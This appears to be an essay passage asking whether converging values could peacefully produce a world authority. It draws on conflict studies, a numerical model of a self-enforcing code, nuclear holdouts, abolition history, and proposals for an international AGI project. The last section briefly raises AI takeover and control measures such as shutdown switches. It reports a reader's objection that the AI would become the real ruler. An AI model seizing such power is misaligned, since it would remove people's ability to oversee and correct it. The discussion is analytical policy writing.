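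A world authority's laws are more like the television, because everyone would have to live under the same ones. Similar values should therefore make such an authority easier to run once it exists, but until then they could give independent states more to fight over. The 2016 version of *War and Relatedness* adds that rulers have more reason to conquer people similar to their own, because such people will be easier for them to govern. Convergence could therefore make conquest a more tempting route to a single decision-maker.

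The statistical finding is open to serious doubt. Genetic distance measures what people want only indirectly, and the controls for geography may miss some of the ways nearness leads to conflict. Related peoples may also fight more because they deal with each other more and have more to quarrel about, which is how Spolaore and Wacziarg explained the pattern in an earlier version of the paper. If so, similar preferences may not cause the conflict at all.

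In *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts*, Bove and Gokmen (2017) studied disputes since 1950 using five measures of cultural distance, based on language, surveys of work-related values and the World Values Survey. On all five measures, culturally distant countries were more likely to fight, although one result could have been due to chance. The estimated increase in the risk of conflict ranged from about 10 percent to about 130 percent. The largest estimate came from the World Values Survey, which covered so few pairs of countries that Bove and Gokmen advise caution. In one alternative test, the effect disappeared for both language measures.

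The difference in dates cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Spolaore and Wacziarg found their pattern after 1945 too. They also measured ancestry, while Bove and Gokmen's measures are closer to present-day values. Peoples with recent common ancestors can have very different values today, as North and South Koreans do, and peoples with distant origins can come to agree. Bove and Gokmen's measures are therefore more relevant to whether convergence would bring peace. But even present-day similarity has no consistent effect. Bove and Gokmen report that earlier studies found less conflict between countries that share a main religion and more between countries that share a main language or ethnic group.

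There is better evidence that democracy and trade reduce war. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that democracies, and countries that traded heavily with each other, were less likely to fight, even after allowing for how closely related their populations were. The spread of liberal values could therefore reduce war by producing more democracies, even if similarity alone does not. The result might be a world of Deutsch's security communities, in which states stay independent but no longer expect to fight each other.

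## Could agreement hold without force?

Countries that no longer expect to fight each other can still leave a common body or refuse to join it. A world authority based on agreement would need some way to keep its members and deal with outsiders, and to be peaceful it would have to do both without an army.

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is the most direct attempt at an answer. Its followers favour one another, which attracts outsiders. Bostrom notes that this works only if enough people already follow the code and can check on each other and enforce compliance.

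### A code that rewards its followers

Suppose a person who follows the code loses 2 units of well-being because it forbids things they would like to do. The favours they receive from other followers are worth 5 units multiplied by the share of people who already follow it.

| Share already following | Favours received | Favours minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | −1 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 3 | 1 |
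| 100% | 5 | 3 |

If more than 40 percent of people follow the code, outsiders gain by joining, and each one who joins increases the gain for the next, so the code spreads to everyone. If fewer than 40 percent follow it, followers do better by giving it up, and the code dies out. Neither outcome requires anyone's values to change. Once everyone follows the code, it is hard to dislodge, because more than 60 percent of people would have to abandon it together before anyone gained by leaving.

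These figures assume that nobody can cheat. Someone who only pretends to follow the code gets the favours without the burden of following it, unless the others find out. If followers expose and exclude half of all impostors, honest people do better than impostors only when more than 80 percent of people follow the code (40 percent divided by the detection rate). If followers catch fewer than 40 percent of impostors, an impostor does better even when everyone else is honest. Bostrom lists surveillance and reliable lie detection among the technologies that might help a single decision-maker to form, and both would make such a code easier to sustain.

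Something else has to bring in the first 40 percent. Shared values could do it, since people who already believe in the code would hardly find it a burden. Values would then need to converge across only 40 percent of the world, and self-interest would bring in the rest. Founders could also pay people to join. At 30 percent membership, the favours are worth 1.5, so a payment of slightly more than 0.5 would make joining worthwhile, and the founders could stop paying once membership passed 40 percent. A disaster might also bring in enough people. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew directly out of world wars.

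A small group can maintain a code if its members mostly deal with each other. If 60 percent of a member's dealings are with fellow members, the favours are worth 3, however small the group is. But outsiders with few ties to the group have little reason to join, so a strict sect can last for centuries without converting its neighbours.

Countries may also change policy because they expect others to. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, partly because its government expected Britain and France to end theirs soon and then press smaller countries to do the same, though Britain did not ban the trade until 1807.

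Followers can also make joining more attractive by harming outsiders. Suppose that, besides favouring each other, they impose on every outsider a loss equal to 3 times the share of people who follow the code. The advantage of joining rises from 5 to 8 times that share, and the threshold falls from 40 to 25 percent. Founders who are short of members therefore have a reason to punish people who stay out.

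An embargo would still count as peaceful, but it could leave a poor country that depends on its neighbours' grain with as little choice as a naval blockade would. The country would have a weaker complaint if the followers merely kept a new benefit to themselves.

### Holdouts

Some countries also lose more by joining than others. Suppose that one country in ten would lose 6, because the code forbids something central to its religion or requires it to give up its nuclear weapons. Even when all the others have joined, the favours are worth only 4.5, so these countries stay out. This fits Assadi's remark that near-universal membership is much easier to imagine than complete membership. He expects that, in practice, a world government would probably come about through a mixture of consent and force.

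Assadi cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as an institution that relies on inducements. It helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power, and withholds that help from any it finds trying to build weapons in violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He calls these rewards and penalties weak, and thinks that if global institutions could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government.

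Nearly every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it. These four would have to give up the most to join, because the treaty would require them to disarm.

The dispute with Iran, which is a member, shows what can happen when inducements fail. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report published by Naharnet, says that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. The agency cannot verify what has happened to 440.9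 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which its head has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful, but Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that its politicians are considering leaving the treaty.

The strikes destroyed much of Iran's nuclear programme, but they also ended most of the monitoring that any such agreement needs. They have divided the other members too. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Iran would not accept a text that criticised its conduct but omitted the attacks on its facilities. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

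A world authority would have few good ways to deal with a nuclear-armed holdout. It could leave the country alone, but it would not be supreme if that country could threaten it. It could pay the country to join, but that would encourage others to hold out for payment too. Or it could attack, but then the route would no longer be peaceful. Reliable missile defence might let the authority safely ignore the holdout, but Assadi points out that the only nuclear power with such a defence might be able to conquer the world.

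### Agreement that followed pressure

Pressure can also change what people believe. Historical records allow a closer look at three of the cases in Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's essay on convergence for Forethought: the Mormon rejection of polygamy, the end of the slave trade, and the embrace of democracy in Germany and Japan.

Mormon leaders were open about the pressure on them. In 1890, the US Supreme Court upheld an Idaho law that denied the vote to church members who merely believed in plural marriage, according to Lyman's *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*. The church's president, Wilford Woodruff, responded that September in *Official Declaration 1*. He promised to obey the laws against plural marriage and advised members to do the same, but he did not call the practice wrong. A year later, he asked a congregation in Utah whether it was wiser to continue and see the government confiscate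 their temples and imprison their leaders, or to obey and keep both. He added that he would have gone to prison himself if God had not commanded the change.

Woodruff's account makes it hard to separate conviction from coercion even in one man's mind. The government that pressured him used courts and prisons, which a peaceful order may also have. But that government already ruled Utah, so the case shows how a supreme authority can change a minority's beliefs but offers little evidence about how such an authority could form.

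Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade largely targeted foreigners. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign and that it cost an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. The British had expected other countries to follow their example quickly. Instead, slave traders switched to the flags of countries that still allowed the trade or did not enforce their bans, and ships carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850.

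Britain bribed and threatened other governments to end the slave trade, and fought a short war with Brazil in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade. They also find that British abolitionists acted less from concern for all humanity than from a religious wish to reform their own society. Much of the change that a theory of convergence would attribute to shared values therefore came from one country's domestic morality, backed by the world's strongest navy.

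*Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention* gives the navy less credit, arguing that accounts of the slave trade to Brazil neglect law, moral norms and Brazil's own role. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes an international consensus that grew from the mid-1840s, and treaties that let states enforce it militarily. Perhaps force made governments act sooner and agreement kept the trade from returning. Britain's West Africa Squadron stopped operating in 1869, and the Atlantic trade did not revive. However, Cuba and Brazil abolished slavery itself in the 1880s, which removed the last large markets.

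In Germany, defeat alone did not change most people's minds about National Socialism. American occupation authorities repeatedly asked Germans whether it had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)* shows that 53 percent chose "a good idea badly carried out" in November 1945 and 55 percent in August 1947. Among people under 30, 68 percent chose it in 1947. The question was loosely worded, and some respondents may have been thinking of jobs or roads. Still, Germans broadly embraced democracy only later, after years of new institutions and rapid economic growth.

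Germany and Japan are also unusual. Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* summarizes Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten's study of every twentieth-century case in which foreigners replaced a country's government. On average, these countries became little more democratic than similar countries that foreigners had left alone. Germany and Japan already had industrial economies and few ethnic divisions, which made success more likely. Most of these cases are evidence against a conqueror's hope that the world's peoples would later come to share its values.

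### Consent to create it, power to keep it

Even a world authority that everyone joined willingly would need some force in reserve, because by definition it must be able to stop threats to its supremacy. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, accepted this in his 1713 plan for perpetual peace in Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted princes to join a federation by contract, but they could never leave. Under the plan, the members would jointly attack any state that broke the treaty or defied their congress.

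Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought force would matter more at the beginning, for the first 40 percent in the numerical example, than for the last 10 percent, where Saint-Pierre would have used his army. He wrote that if the federation existed for a single day, it would last forever, because its members would learn from experience that they all gained from it. But he believed that only a revolution could establish it, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

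Supporters of a peaceful route can reply that every liberal state also rests on both consent and force. Most people pay their taxes without a visit from the police, partly because they know others have to pay too. The police deal with the few who refuse. A world authority could work the same way. In the example, a fine of 2 for staying out would persuade even the countries with a joining cost of 6, since by joining they would gain favours worth 4.5 and avoid the fine, for a total benefit of 6.5.

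This is a good answer to anyone who thinks consent and enforcement are incompatible. It is less convincing about holdouts, because a country, unlike a tax evader, may have an army. Dissidents under a world authority would also have no other country to move to, unlike those in a liberal state.

A decision-maker created by agreement might also stop needing it. Bostrom thinks a single decision-maker might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Its subjects could then not undo a mistake, whether the despotism Kant feared or the harmful drift in values that worries Hanson.

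A right to leave would protect people better. An authority can be able to stop a region from seceding and choose not to, as when Britain let Scotland vote on independence in 2014. But Britain could have lost Scotland and remained a state, whereas a world authority that let a well-armed region go might create a rival and lose the supremacy that defined it.

### A faster route through AI

Even by Wendt's estimate, a world state could take a century or more to form, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) could produce a world authority much sooner.

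Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it will follow, and that the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AI then greatly accelerates AI research, the project could soon have systems far more capable than anyone else's. The project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army very rapidly and disarm other powers without bloodshed. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one.

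MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that this will happen. It depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts, how far a single project can keep the gains to itself, and who runs that project. A company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take it over. Other countries might force a single government to share its AI by threatening war or refusing to supply equipment for making chips. They would find it harder to resist a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain.

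They nevertheless prefer a coalition of democratic governments, because its members could restrain one that became authoritarian. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of the note posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a simple calculation. If each leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and four would have to conspire, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The calculation assumes that no member can act alone and that the leaders are independent, though authoritarian movements often rise in several countries at once.

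MacAskill's more detailed plan, *An international project to develop AGI* (Forethought), gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as when to release a model, need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could also block those. The other founding countries would have some protection, because every founding country's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

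The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Together they have about 9 percent of the world's people, and most belong to the group of rich Western countries whose views on personal freedom have moved away from the rest of the world's. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people matters far more for moral diversity than going from 100 million to eight billion, but a larger number of people does not guarantee a wider range of views. They also cite a survey in which 64 percent of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

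They want the first rules to be temporary, since people could design a better system later with AI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed in the meantime. Otherwise, a member could create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote the rest.

The plan for outsiders resembles Bostrom's code. Countries would be in good standing if they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. These countries would receive part of the profits, access to some of the AI systems, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill and Hadshar consider such assurances important because countries that feared a world government might steal the models, neglect safety to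 catch up, or bomb the data centres.

These promises would be hard to believe. Before the coalition had such powerful AI, outsiders could punish it for breaking its word, but perhaps not afterwards, so those who distrusted it would have good reason to act early. The members could build some limits into the AI, and MacAskill suggests preventing it from being loyal to any single country or person. But the members could later vote to change those limits. One LessWrong reader objected that the AI would become the real ruler in any case. MacAskill and Hadshar assume that developers can make AGI do what they intend.

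MacAskill presents both notes as unfinished work that he does not plan to continue. He has also become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only mildly. If so, or if several projects advance together, perhaps no coalition will gain such a lead, and slow changes in the world's values could still affect what kind of authority people accept.

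If one project did gain that lead, global convergence would come too late to decide who governed. Agreement among the coalition's governments would matter far more, because they would have to trust each other with the technology and choose what the AI should value. Other peoples might later approve of the outcome, as Mormons came to reject polygamy, but their approval would be a result of the authority's power, not its source. The route would not be peaceful if countries accepted the coalition's terms because it could disarm them, even if it never threatened to. When the temporary rules expired, the members would negotiate with each other, while outsiders would have little left to bargain with.
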